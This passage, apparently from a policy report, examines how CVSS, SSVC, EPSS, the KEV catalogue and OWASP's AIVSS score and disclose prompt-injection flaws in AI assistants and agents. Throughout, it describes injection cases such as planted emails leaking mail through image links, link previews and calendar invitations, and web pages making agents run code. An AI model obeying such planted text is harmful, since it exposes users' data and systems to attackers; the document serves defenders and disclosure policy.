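The two therefore have the same score in CVSS 4.0, although one leaks a system prompt and the other runs an attacker's commands. Version 3.1 separated them by two points because it counted all three of DeepSeek-Reasonix's Low impacts. In 4.0, both flaws are in the lowest group for impact, where one Low impact scores the same as three.

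The first set also makes a user's request quite important to the score. Vibe-Trading scores 8.7 with passive interaction. If its agent read the hostile web page on a schedule instead of at a user's request, the attack would move to the top level and score 9.3.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

Suppose a planted email makes the assistant leak messages once in 20 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 50 emails has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Fourteen emails are enough for a better than even chance. Sending them costs almost nothing, although a burst of similar messages might attract attention.

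No CVSS base metric records how often an attack succeeds. In version 3.1, a scorer can account for an attack that sometimes fails only by changing Attack Complexity from Low to High. For Vibe-Trading, that would lower the score from 8.8 to 7.5, whether the attack worked once in two attempts or once in 2,000. For version 4.0, FIRST states that Attack Complexity doesn't depend on how much time or how many attempts an attacker needs.

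The Attack Requirements metric comes closer. FIRST writes that an attack "may succeed only occasionally" unless the attacker acts to overcome the conditions this metric covers, and that a race condition may need several attempts against one target. The randomness in a model's answers resembles a race condition because it arises naturally from running the system, so a scorer could reasonably choose "Present" for any injection that works only some of the time. Amazon chose that value for the third Strands flaw without giving its reason, while VulnCheck chose "None" for Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha. But the metric has only those two values, so it also gives the same score to an injection that works one time in two and one that works one time in 2,000.

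Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the attack averages 5% because it always works on one mailbox in 20 and never on the rest. Sending 50 emails to one mailbox then succeeds only 5% of the time, but sending one email to each of 50 randomly chosen mailboxes gives the attacker a 92% chance of reaching at least one vulnerable mailbox. Real systems probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, as Gray Swan's tests suggest. A useful record would therefore give the success rates for one attempt and for many attempts against the same target, along with the model and settings tested.

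Base metrics are meant to describe qualities that stay constant over time and across customers. A prompt injection's success rate can change when the developer updates the model or a customer switches to another one. Gray Swan found large differences between models, but two customers running the same application with different models would see the same base score.

### The same injection with different tools

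The harm from an injection depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do. The email assistant in the table below runs on the same model and receives similar planted emails in each case, and only its abilities change. The CVSS 3.1 scores are based on the assumptions that the user's request for a summary counts as user interaction and that the scope is unchanged.

| What the attacker can achieve | Impacts | 3.1 score |
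|---|---|---|
| Put an insult in the summary | None | 0.0 |
| Leave out an important message | Low integrity | 4.3 |
| Also send private mail out through an image | High confidentiality, Low integrity | 7.1 |
| Run any command on the user's computer | High for all three | 8.8 |

A scorer cannot give the model itself a meaningful base score, because the impact of a prompt injection depends on the product around the model. This is another reason to assign a CVE ID to each product, where the scorer can at least identify a particular harm.

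Impact is also hard to score for products that customers configure themselves. Strands Agents Tools is a library, and its developers can't know whether a customer's agent will have access to a test account or a bank's payment system. FIRST tells scorers to base the score on the "reasonable worst-case impact" across different installations. This default is sensible, but it can overstate the danger to a customer whose agent has few permissions.

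Customers can correct for this with the environmental metrics, which let them replace any of the supplier's values with their own. If a clinic has blocked outside images and the assistant has no other way to send mail out, the clinic can change confidentiality from High to None, which lowers the score from 7.1 to 4.3. The score for an isolated agent with no secrets to steal would fall by a similar amount.

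This requires the clinic to know which tools the supplier had in mind, and to repeat the work whenever someone connects the assistant to another system. A short description such as Microsoft's for EchoLeak gives the clinic little information for this. FIRST recommends labelling a score made from base metrics alone "CVSS-B", to distinguish it from one that a customer has adjusted. According to FIRST, suppliers and databases such as NVD typically provide only base scores.

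### Whether a fix exists

The base metrics don't record whether anyone can fix a flaw. Vibe-Trading has a fixed version and LangAlpha's record lists none, yet the two flaws have the same vectors and scores under both versions of CVSS.

Version 3.1 has an optional metric called Remediation Level, which scorers apply after calculating the base score. An official fix multiplies the score by 0.95, a temporary fix by 0.96 and an unofficial workaround by 0.97. With no fix available, the score stays the same. Vibe-Trading's 8.8 would therefore fall to 8.4, while LangAlpha's would remain 8.8.

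The effect is small, but it can move a flaw into a lower severity band. EchoLeak's score drops from 9.3 ("Critical") to 8.9 ("High") if the scorer counts Microsoft's repair as an official fix and changes nothing else. FIRST reasons that urgency decreases as a permanent remedy becomes available. But for an administrator deciding what to install today, a patch they haven't yet applied can make a flaw more urgent, because they can apply it immediately.

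Scorers often publish the unadjusted score anyway. VulDB's vector for DeepSeek-Reasonix includes values for an official fix and public proof-of-concept code. Together, these would lower its CVSS 3.1 score to 5.7, but the record lists the base score of 6.3.

Even when scorers use it, Remediation Level can't identify an unpatchable class. "Unavailable" means that there is no solution or that customers can't apply it, so it covers both a bug the supplier will fix next week and a model's susceptibility to planted text, which nobody knows how to remove. Leaving the metric undefined has the same effect on the score as choosing "Unavailable". "Official Fix" requires a complete solution from the supplier, so an update that only rewrites a system prompt shouldn't qualify, though a supplier may well call it an official fix.

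The summary of changes in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists Remediation Level as retired. Version 4.0 also adds six supplemental metrics that don't affect the score: Safety, Automatable, Recovery, Value Density, Vulnerability Response Effort and Provider Urgency.

Vulnerability Response Effort seems the most likely replacement. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0* explains that it indicates how much effort customers need to mitigate a flaw or plan its repair. The metric is useful, but it doesn't measure how completely a repair removes the flaw. Installing an update that rewrites a prompt takes little effort, and Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak took customers none, but both leave the model susceptible. Replacing thousands of faulty factory controllers takes enormous effort and removes the flaw entirely.

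The metric is still useful for some design-level flaws. A supplier could rate the effort as high if customers had to reduce an agent's permissions and reorganise their work around the change. Administrators would then know not to expect a quick update. They still wouldn't know whether the change would remove the danger, because no value of the metric means "no complete fix is known".

The Automatable metric is relevant to repeated attempts because it records whether an attacker can automate an attack across many targets. Sending thousands of planted emails is easy to automate, but the metric doesn't record how many would work, so it has the same limitation as Attack Requirements.

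CNAs also seem to make little use of these metrics. The six records in the table above and the one for the Johnson Controls installer all have 4.0 scores, but none gives a value for Vulnerability Response Effort. Three list it as "not defined" and four omit it. To learn whether an update removed a prompt injection, a customer would have to check the supplier's advisory, which may not explain it.

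### Severity and risk

FIRST can reasonably answer that CVSS was never designed to do what its critics want. The 4.0 user guide has a heading stating that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". Severity is how bad a flaw is in itself, while risk also depends on who might exploit it and what a particular organisation could lose. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 also puts threat and exposure outside CVSS's scope. IBM's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* cites FIRST's position that a CVSS assessment can't replace a comprehensive risk assessment.

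This answer works well for deployment, because only the clinic knows what its assistant can reach, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* advises customers to look beyond the base score. It also works fairly well for fixability. A flaw that lets a stranger read the inbox does the same damage whether or not a patch exists, so a measure of damage can leave the patch out. The CVE record could instead show whether a patch exists, if CNAs said more clearly what their updates changed.

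CVSS treats the difficulty of an attack as part of severity, and version 4.0 has a metric that covers attacks needing several attempts. The likelihood that an attempt succeeds is therefore within the scope FIRST chose for CVSS, but the available values are too coarse for language models.

FIRST would still have a practical reason to keep success rates out of the base score. The rates depend on the tester, as Anthropic's and Rehberger's very different figures suggest, even allowing for the different products. They also change when a supplier switches models. A measured success rate would fit better among CVSS's threat metrics, which cover things that change over time. In version 4.0, the only threat metric is Exploit Maturity, which records whether exploit code is public or attackers have used it, but not how often the attack works.

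## Other ranking methods, and the duties that depend on a score or a listing

Other methods besides CVSS rank vulnerabilities by how reliably an attack works, how much freedom an AI agent has, or whether attackers already use the flaw. Some organisations must repair a flaw within days if it has a certain rating or appears on a certain list, and those deadlines are hard to meet when no patch exists.

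### Four methods tested on 56 attacks

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests how well CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) distinguish between attacks on language models. DREAD rates a flaw's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating combines likelihood with impact. SSVC recommends how urgently to act, based on the answers to a few questions about the flaw.

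The researchers collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, copying a model and poisoning its training data. They estimated that specialists might need months or years to rate everything by hand, so they had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI do it. They averaged the three answers for each factor and reviewed the reasoning themselves.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan then measured how much the answers varied between attacks, since a question that gets the same answer for every attack can't help rank them. They found little variation and concluded that many of the factors suit language models poorly, particularly those with a fixed set of values, as in CVSS. More general factors separated the attacks better.

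The low variation may also arise because the researchers rated attack techniques, mostly from research papers, and the harm from a technique depends on the product an attacker uses it against. CVE records for prompt injection have CVSS 4.0 scores as far apart as 2.1 and 8.7. Some of that spread comes from scorers' judgement, but the spread still shows that CVSS can distinguish between prompt injections once the scorer knows what the product can do.

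Using models as raters is a bigger weakness. To check the method, the researchers compared the models' answers with existing assessments of nine ordinary CVEs. The CVSS answers matched completely for seven, but the SSVC answers matched for only one. The researchers still described the results as closely aligned and attributed the differences mainly to changes in technology since the original assessments.

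That could explain the two cases where the models changed "active" exploitation to "proof of concept", since attackers may have lost interest in an old flaw. It doesn't explain the three where they reduced the technical impact from total to partial, because a flaw's age doesn't reduce what an attacker gains by exploiting it.

Even the agreement on CVSS is weak evidence, because the nine CVE IDs date from 2014 to 2019 and their public scores may have been in the models' training data. The same would not be true of the 56 attacks. Newer models may rate attacks more accurately, but a convincing test would need specialists to score the same attacks, in named products, without seeing the models' scores.

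### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which takes the product into account. According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, version 0.8 came out for community review on 19 March 2026, and OWASP had not yet ratified a version 1.0. The security company Spektion says AIVSS combines a CVE's CVSS 4.0 base score with a separate score for the risks of AI agents. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, which describes an earlier version, says the second score measures how much agents' autonomy, memory and cooperation with each other make a flaw worse.

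Most of these factors describe the deployment rather than the flaw. Suppose two clinics use the same email assistant, with the same image leak. One lets the assistant only summarise mail, while the other also lets it send messages and save instructions for later. The CVSS base score is the same for both, but the second clinic should get a higher agent score. A CNA therefore couldn't give the CVE record a single AIVSS score that was right for every customer.

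*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool based on the method, sensibly keeps each CVE's own CVSS score and has the user link the CVE to particular AI systems and mark the risk factors it affects in each one.

However, the tool lets users mix CVSS versions, which can change the order of their priorities. The Strands flaw that revealed passwords scores higher than the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw under both versions, 6.5 to 6.3 in version 3.1 and 5.9 to 5.3 in version 4.0. If a user enters the 4.0 score for Strands and the 3.1 score for DeepSeek-Reasonix, the order reverses.

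One AIVSS factor, "non-determinism", does describe the flaw. The scorer considers whether the vulnerability appears inconsistently, which makes it harder to detect. This seems to treat an unreliable attack as more dangerous, whereas a CVSS scorer who takes unreliability into account can only lower the score. Both views have some merit, because an attack that works one time in 20 does less damage per attempt, but testers may also miss it. AIVSS combines the two scores, so the effects may partly cancel out.

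*OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* also suggests that CVSS 4.0 may systematically underrate flaws in agents. This is plausible for Vikunja's low score, but less convincing for Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, which score high without any addition for autonomy.

OWASP intends AIVSS scores to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or stop using it. They can do any of these without waiting for a patch, so AIVSS could be useful for design-level flaws even if its scores are imprecise.

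### SSVC and the record for REMS

SSVC avoids combining scores into a number at all. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds three SSVC answers to many CVE records. CIRCL's copy of MITRE's entry for prompt injection shows its answers for CVE-2026-126767, the flaw that lets logged-in users read the hidden system prompt of the REMS chat assistant:

- Exploitation: "poc", meaning that a proof of concept is public but CISA knows of no attacks
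- Automatable: "no"
- Technical impact: "partial"

CISA recorded these answers within a day of the record's publication. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines the last two. A flaw is automatable if attackers can reliably automate the first four steps of an attack: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. The technical impact is total if the attacker gains complete control of the software or can read everything on the system, and partial if the control or exposure is limited.

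"Partial" seems right for a leaked system prompt. "No" is less obvious for automation, because anyone with an account could script the request. CISA gives no reasons for its answers, but it may have chosen "no" because an attacker would first need an account at each organisation that uses REMS, which is difficult to automate.

The definition of "partial" includes exploits that give the attacker "an importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control", which could matter a great deal for language models. A planted email that takes over an agent once in 2,000 attempts could therefore be rated partial, while one that works every time would be rated total. No CVSS base metric makes this distinction.

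CERT/CC doesn't give a number for "importantly low", though, and the scorer has to decide whether to count one attempt or a whole campaign. Counting the whole campaign is better when an attacker can easily send more emails.

DeepSeek-Reasonix has the same three SSVC answers as REMS, although its flaw is more dangerous. These answers distinguish the two flaws no better than CVSS 4.0 does. CISA may have followed VulDB's low impact ratings or thought the attack unlikely to succeed.

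### Predicting whether attackers will use a flaw

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE, as AI Analytics explains. It does not measure how much harm they would do. In vuln.today's copy of MITRE's entry for prompt injection, no estimate was much above 1% on 23 November 2026. The estimate for MoviePilot was 1.0%, and the one for LangAlpha was 0.43%, which put it in the 36th percentile.

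These low figures may be correct, since few people use some of these products. They could also reflect a lack of data, because nobody can learn to predict a kind of attack from incidents that organisations didn't notice or report. The theft of an email, for example, may leave no trace that a conventional security tool would recognise.

EPSS is of little use for hosted AI products. It gives no estimate for a flaw without a CVE ID, and the flaw in Gemini's calendar feature seems not to have an ID. When a flaw does have one, the supplier may have fixed it before publishing it, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, in which case customers can't act on a forecast of future attacks. They might want to know how likely an attacker is to find another route to the same data, but that route would have a different CVE ID, if it had one at all.

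### What it takes to enter the KEV catalogue

CISA's KEV catalogue lists only flaws that attackers have already used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing:

- The flaw has a CVE ID.
- There is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it.
- There is a clear remediation action, such as an update from the supplier.

SecurityWeek reports that a workaround or mitigation also satisfies the third condition, so an unpatchable flaw can still meet it. CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* explains that a listing would do defenders little good if they had nothing to act on. CISA staff look for a patch or official advice, and if they can't find any, they press the manufacturer to provide some.

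A design-level flaw can therefore enter the catalogue, as HTTP/2 Rapid Reset did, if defenders have some way to limit the damage. For a prompt injection, the remediation action could be an instruction to turn off the assistant's web browsing. The general susceptibility of language models to prompt injection could not be listed, because it has no CVE ID.

The condition about evidence raises another difficulty. *CISA KEV* quotes CISA as defining active exploitation in terms of the "execution of malicious code". An attack like EchoLeak can steal files without running anything a security analyst would call malicious code, because the attacker supplies only English sentences. But CISA probably doesn't apply the definition so strictly, since the Rapid Reset attackers didn't need to run code on their targets either.

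None of the 17 prompt-injection records on vuln.today is in KEV, but vuln.today's list leaves out prompt injections recorded under other weakness types, and some of those could be in KEV. EchoLeak is unlikely to be listed, because Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

The catalogue includes software that supports AI products. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that on 2 September CISA added flaws in the workflow tool Kestra, the web framework Starlette and LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models. Attackers are therefore clearly interested in AI systems, although no prompt injection is known to be in the catalogue.

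### Federal deadlines

A KEV listing has legal force for US federal civilian agencies. Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, agencies normally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE ID dated from before 2021. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which updates that system. Agencies must adopt the new directive's deadlines by 7 December 2026.

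The directive doesn't use CVSS scores. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) calls this the directive's largest change, because organisations have usually started from CVSS and may have set a deadline such as 14 days for a critical flaw. Agencies now consider whether the flaw is in KEV, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, and the SSVC answers on automation and impact. The table below condenses CERT/CC's list of the 16 possible combinations.

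| Automatable, impact | Not in KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | In KEV, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| No, total | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Yes, partial | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes, total | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and investigation | 3 days and investigation |

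The REMS flaw belongs in the first row. It was probably not in KEV when CISA assessed it, because CISA recorded only a proof of concept. An agency would have 60 days to fix it on a publicly exposed system, and could wait until the next major upgrade on any other system. The same deadlines apply to DeepSeek-Reasonix, although its supplier has released a fixed version and the REMS record lists none.

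Agencies can look up most of the answers. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) states that CISA publishes the KEV status and both SSVC answers for every CVE ID. Carpenter, however, notes that SSVC data haven't traditionally covered all CVEs and that few commercial tools support this way of setting priorities. NIST had committed to adding the data to the NVD from 17 June 2026.

Agencies have to determine for themselves which of their systems are publicly exposed, and indirect prompt injection makes that hard. CERT/CC defines an exposed system as one that untrusted people can access over a public network. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* adds that agencies must identify systems that outsiders can reach through an IP address routable across the internet.

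An email assistant on an employee's laptop may have no such address, so an agency could reasonably classify it as not exposed. But anyone can send text to its model by emailing the employee. For a flaw with total impact that attackers couldn't reliably automate, the deadline would be 14 days if the assistant were classified as exposed, but the next major upgrade if it weren't. For indirect injection, it would make more sense to base exposure on whether strangers' text can reach the model.

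The other two answers are also open to interpretation for the assistant's image leak. Attackers can send thousands of emails automatically, but the attack may work only when an employee asks for a summary and the model follows the email's instructions. The impact may be total if the attacker can obtain everything the assistant can read, or partial if each email extracts only a few messages. Depending on the answers, an unlisted flaw could have a three-day deadline or could wait until the next upgrade. EchoLeak's possible CVSS scores varied for similar reasons.

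### Complying without a patch

The directive's deadlines assume that an agency has a patch to install. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, criticises CISA's guidance for not addressing vulnerabilities with no available patch. Under the guidance, agencies install the available patch by default and should contact CISA if they have severe difficulty doing so. The alert calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

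One option for an agency with an exposed REMS server is to move it behind a private network. Inside Privacy reports that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline, which here would move from 60 days to the next major upgrade. The server would be harder to reach from outside, but the flaw would remain. The attacker in this case is a user with an account, and anyone who could still log in could still read the system prompt.

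Turning off the chat assistant, if REMS allows it, would be a better response, because it would remove the flawed feature and let the agency keep using the rest of the product. If the assistant were essential and the leaked instructions sensitive, the agency might have to withdraw REMS. Withdrawal would probably be out of proportion to the harm if the leaked system prompt contained no secrets.

This choice is more serious for LangAlpha, whose record also lists no fix, because planted web content can make its agent run code and reveal secrets. Taking the server off the internet would help only if the agent also lost access to outside content. An organisation could remove the secrets, but an attacker could still run code in the agent's workspace. It could also turn off web access or code execution, but the agent would then lose much of its usefulness. If neither restriction is acceptable, the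 organisation can only stop using the product or accept the risk.

An agency can also meet a deadline by installing a patch that only rewrites a system prompt and doesn't remove the danger. A supplier would protect its customers better by disabling the dangerous feature by default, but if CISA checked only the version number, an agency that installed either update would look equally compliant.

The most urgent cases also require investigating whether attackers have already entered the system. Inside Privacy lists the recommended steps, which include preserving the contents of a computer's memory within 24 hours of a KEV listing and producing a report within 72 hours. For a prompt injection, the most useful evidence would be the hostile text and a log of what the agent read and did. Without that log, an agency could follow the schedule and still not know whether its agent had followed an attacker's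 instructions.

Organisations outside the federal government may instead set deadlines by CVSS score, such as the 14 days for a critical flaw in Carpenter's example. Under such a policy, a hospital would have had 14 days after MD5 received its new score of 9.8 to find and replace each use of MD5 where collisions mattered. The work is reasonable, but a new score for an old weakness is a poor reason to require it within 14 days.

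A severity-based deadline can have the opposite effect on a prompt injection. Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, but NVD didn't. If scorers disagreed this way about software that customers run themselves, a customer's choice of database could determine whether the 14-day limit applied, and so how long the flaw remained.

### Government cloud services

For hosted products, the supplier has to make most of these changes. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, will require providers to adopt its new rules on finding and reporting vulnerabilities by 7 December 2026, to match CISA's directive. The consultancy InfusionPoints (2026) says providers must continuously check their full service, "not just CVEs".

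If that reading is correct, a provider couldn't ignore a harmful prompt injection just because nobody had assigned it a CVE ID. The rules might cover a flaw like the one in Gemini's calendar feature if it occurred in a certified service. The provider could meet its obligations by blocking the route that lets private data out, even though the model remained susceptible to prompt injection. If it couldn't block that route, it would have to limit what the assistant could read or turn the feature off.

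## Whether disclosing one instance at a time suits a class that cannot be fixed

A cloud provider that blocks one route for data to leave an assistant may hear about another a month later. If the provider can fix the two separately, the CVE rules treat them as two vulnerabilities. The security industry has long disclosed ordinary flaws one at a time in this way. The practice also has advantages for prompt injection, although it covers less of the problem than it does for SQL injection.

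### What a separate ID for each flaw achieves

One argument for numbering each flaw is that a supplier can block a single harm even if it can't repair the model. The others are that a number lets customers act on the flaw and gives researchers credit for finding it, and that a public record puts pressure on suppliers that would rather do nothing.

The premise about single harms holds up well where ordinary code blocks the harm. If an email assistant no longer loads images from unknown addresses, no wording can make it leak messages through an image. In *No CVE, no problem*, a post from the security company Zafran, Keller reports that the CVE Program's AI Working Group made a similar distinction in its early work. The group suggested that an injection that only gets past a detector should generally not have a CVE ID, but that an injection with a familiar security consequence, such as exposing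 personal data, could.

Keller also says that when a flaw has no CVE ID, findings end up scattered across blogs and code repositories, suppliers use different names for the same issue, and scanners have nothing specific to search for. His example is seven issues in ChatGPT that attackers might use to leak personal data, and he says that flaws of this kind typically get no CVE ID.

CVE IDs are most useful for software that customers install, and OpenAI (2025) generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. Its policy limits IDs to exploitable, "important" issues and excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, which it treats as safety matters. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but an injection that steals files would probably qualify if it worked through an installed program and probably wouldn't if it worked through the ChatGPT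 website.

The problem with that division is that a hosted flaw can leave customers with work besides installing updates, even after the supplier has repaired it. After a flaw like the one in Gemini's calendar feature, they could search for signs of an attack, and after the third Strands flaw they had to replace their credentials.

Researchers value credit, but they can get it without a CVE ID. OpenAI offers to name them in advisories and release notes, and may pay them through its bug-bounty programme. Credit for each flaw can also encourage the wrong kind of work, because a researcher may get three IDs for reporting three leaks separately but only one for showing the supplier how to block all three with one change. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Stig Palmquist, who spoke about the burden on open-source maintainers, called for stronger incentives to fix vulnerabilities as well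 as find them.

The rules give some support to the argument about pressure, because a supplier's refusal to assign an ID is not always final. MITRE, acting as a CNA of last resort, can assign an ID within another CNA's scope after a valid dispute over that CNA's refusal, if that CNA belongs to the part of the programme that MITRE oversees.

It is less clear that a published record makes a supplier act. Tenable published the Windsurf record in October 2025, and more than a year later it still listed no fix. The supplier may have done nothing, or it may have fixed the flaw without anyone updating the record. Either case is weak evidence that records put pressure on suppliers, since even a supplier that fixes a flaw gets no credit for it if nobody updates the record.

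### The objections

Anyone can rephrase an instruction, so critics can object that the instances will never run out. But forty wordings of one attack already count as a single vulnerability under the CVE rules. An assistant has far fewer ways to send data out, and its developers can list them all, at least in principle, because they wrote the code for each one.

The objection to disclosing one instance at a time is much stronger when the harm is in the answer itself. If a planted email makes a summary leave out a bank's fraud warning, the harm reaches the user through the summary, which the supplier cannot block without removing the feature. Assigning each such case its own CVE ID would produce many records that list no fixed version and give customers roughly the same information.

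The word "fixed" may also mislead buyers about the class. Repairing one SQL injection doesn't prove there are no others, and a supplier could argue that buyers should know this. But a supplier can end a series of SQL injections with parameterised queries and has no equivalent for prompt injection, so a fixed prompt injection is weaker evidence about the rest of the product.

CNAs could reduce this problem by adding one sentence to the description. For the image leak, they could write that the update stops the app from loading outside images but that the model may still follow instructions in an email. The rules allow this, and it would help the clinic more than a more precise score would.

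Suppliers that disclose more can also look worse than those that disclose less. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 security bugs in a recent Chrome update, compared with 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. Google found 401 of the 433 itself. A buyer who looked only at the totals would think Chrome had become almost 40 times worse, but most of the increase probably came from Google's use of AI to look for bugs.

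At the CVE Program's forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, and that the catalogue is growing partly because more organisations are reporting what they find. He is right about what CVE counts mean, but purchasing departments can still compare them.

Disclosure policies further distort the comparison for prompt injection. GitLab publishes records for flaws that its own staff find. OpenAI's policy covers only flaws that people find outside its standard internal security processes. OpenAI's own model found the attack in which Atlas sent a resignation letter, so that attack appears to fall outside the policy. In November 2026, GitLab had three records under MITRE's entry for prompt injection and OpenAI had none, but those totals are almost no help in judging whose products are safer.

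Finally, a supplier can change the model without changing the product's version number. The 2026 rules let a CNA identify affected products by date, but this only helps if somebody publishes the date of the change. A new model could easily undo a repair that consisted of extra instructions in the system prompt, because it may follow them less reliably, but it can't reopen an image route that ordinary code has closed.

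### An assistant with three CVE records

Suppose a clinic installs an assistant that reads its email and manages its calendar. In March, a researcher shows that a planted email can make version 5.0 leak messages by putting their text in the web address of an image. The supplier publishes a CVE record and releases version 5.1, which no longer loads external images.

In June, another researcher gets messages out through link previews, and version 5.2 turns the previews off. In September, a third makes the assistant copy private messages into a calendar event and invite the attacker. Version 5.3 no longer lets the assistant invite anyone outside the clinic. Each flaw gets its own ID because the supplier could fix it without fixing the others.

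There is also a fourth route, which nobody has reported. The table shows the chance that one planted email leaks data for each route its author could choose. The model is the same for every route and follows the planted instruction in one email out of 20.

| Version | Image | Link preview | Calendar invitation | Unreported route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5.1 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
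| 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The clinic learns from the three records that it should run version 5.3 and that three specific ways of stealing data no longer work. An attacker who relies on published research now gets nothing, which is an improvement. The clinic can also see that the supplier responds to reports. A careful administrator might notice that all three flaws let data out, conclude that the assistant can make too many outside connections, and restrict them at the firewall, which could block the fourth route before anyone finds it.

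The records omit the last column of the table. Someone who discovers the fourth route in October has the same chance of success with each email as the first researcher had in March. The records also omit how often the model follows planted text, and that a planted email can still corrupt a summary. If the supplier switched to a model that followed the planted text in one email out of five, the risk through the fourth route would rise from 5% to 20%, and all three records would still be accurate without any edits.

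Suppose two competitors sell the same assistant. One responded to the March report by sending all outgoing requests through a single check that allows only addresses the user has typed. It has one CVE record and probably the safer product. The other ignored every report it received, nobody escalated them, and it has no CVE records. A buyer who preferred the supplier with fewer records would choose the one that ignored the reports.

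The supplier could estimate how many routes remain with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams search version 5.0 independently, each finds three routes, and two routes are on both lists. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 3 × 3 ÷ 2, or 4.5 routes in total. The teams have found four different routes between them, so perhaps one is left. If their lists had nothing in common, the supplier should expect many more.

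The estimate will be too low if some routes are much easier to find, because both teams will find the easy ones. Three routes is also a tiny sample. Still, repeated reports of one flaw are some evidence that a search is nearing its end, and CVE records leave them out because a second report doesn't get another ID. Duplicates are a burden for whoever has to process them, and participants at the CVE Program's forum mostly described them that way.

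### Other ways to tell defenders about the class

The clinic could learn more about its assistant from information that covers the whole product or model. The options differ in who must keep that information current and how it could prove inadequate for a defender.

| Method | What a defender learns | Who maintains it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CVE ID for the class | The product shares a known problem | A CNA, with help from suppliers | Every product stays "affected" and no ticket closes |
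| A standing advisory for each product | What the assistant can read and do, and which protections don't rely on the model | The supplier | It becomes outdated or too vague |
| A declaration of weakness types | Which weaknesses the supplier admits the product has | The supplier | Every assistant declares the same ones |
| Attack success rates for each model release | How often attacks worked in a stated test | The model's developer or an independent tester | The tests are too easy, or attackers adapt |
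| AI flaw reports | How a system misbehaved, even if no fix exists | An organisation that collects reports | Companies don't report, or the published lessons are too general |

MITRE's entry already gives prompt injection a common name, so a single CVE ID isn't needed for that. Rule 4.2.14 might allow one for harms that nobody can prevent, but a scanner that used it would permanently flag every assistant the clinic owned.

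The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot that explores letting suppliers add their own product's status to the record for a flaw in an upstream component. This could make shared IDs more informative. It would have helped with HTTP/2 Rapid Reset, where each customer had to look up every supplier's advisory. But with prompt injection, nearly every supplier would have to enter "affected", and a buyer would have good reason to doubt the few that entered "not affected".

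A standing advisory looks more promising. For the assistant with three CVEs, it could explain that the model may follow planted text and list every way the app can contact the outside world. It could also name the current model and the date it last changed. The supplier would update the advisory whenever it changed the model or gave the assistant another tool, and each CVE record could link to it. The clinic would then see the remaining risk when it installed version 5.1.

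But the supplier writes the advisory and may prefer reassuring generalities. Scanners also can't easily use a page of prose, so someone at the clinic has to read it.

Software could process a declaration of weakness types more easily, but every honest supplier would list CWE-1427 for its assistant, so that entry wouldn't help the clinic choose between assistants. A supplier could make its declaration more useful by also stating which related weaknesses it has dealt with, such as missing authorisation checks (CWE-862) and unchecked model output (CWE-1426). Researchers could then test those claims, and a CNA could consider any that proved false when deciding whether the product had a vulnerability.

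The largest gap in the three records is how often the model obeys planted text, and published attack rates would fill it. Gray Swan's tests suggest that such rates can distinguish one model from another. The publisher would have to state the model, its settings, the number of attempts, which safeguards were on and whether the attacker could adapt to failures. Anthropic's result for Opus 5 depended on its safeguards, so a percentage alone could easily mislead a buyer.

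Low rates also take many attempts to measure. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Detecting a change between releases takes many more. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 2,300 attempts on each release. Software can easily run that many, but a fixed set of attacks still wouldn't represent someone like Rehberger, who adapts his attack to the defences.

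AI flaw reports would suit cases where nobody can name an affected version or a fix. A report on the missing fraud warning could describe the model, the tools it had, the planted text and how often the attack worked. Its writer wouldn't need to decide whether the assistant or the model was at fault. But it is hard to find an organisation that companies will trust with these reports and that will publish something useful from them.

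### Proposals and existing channels

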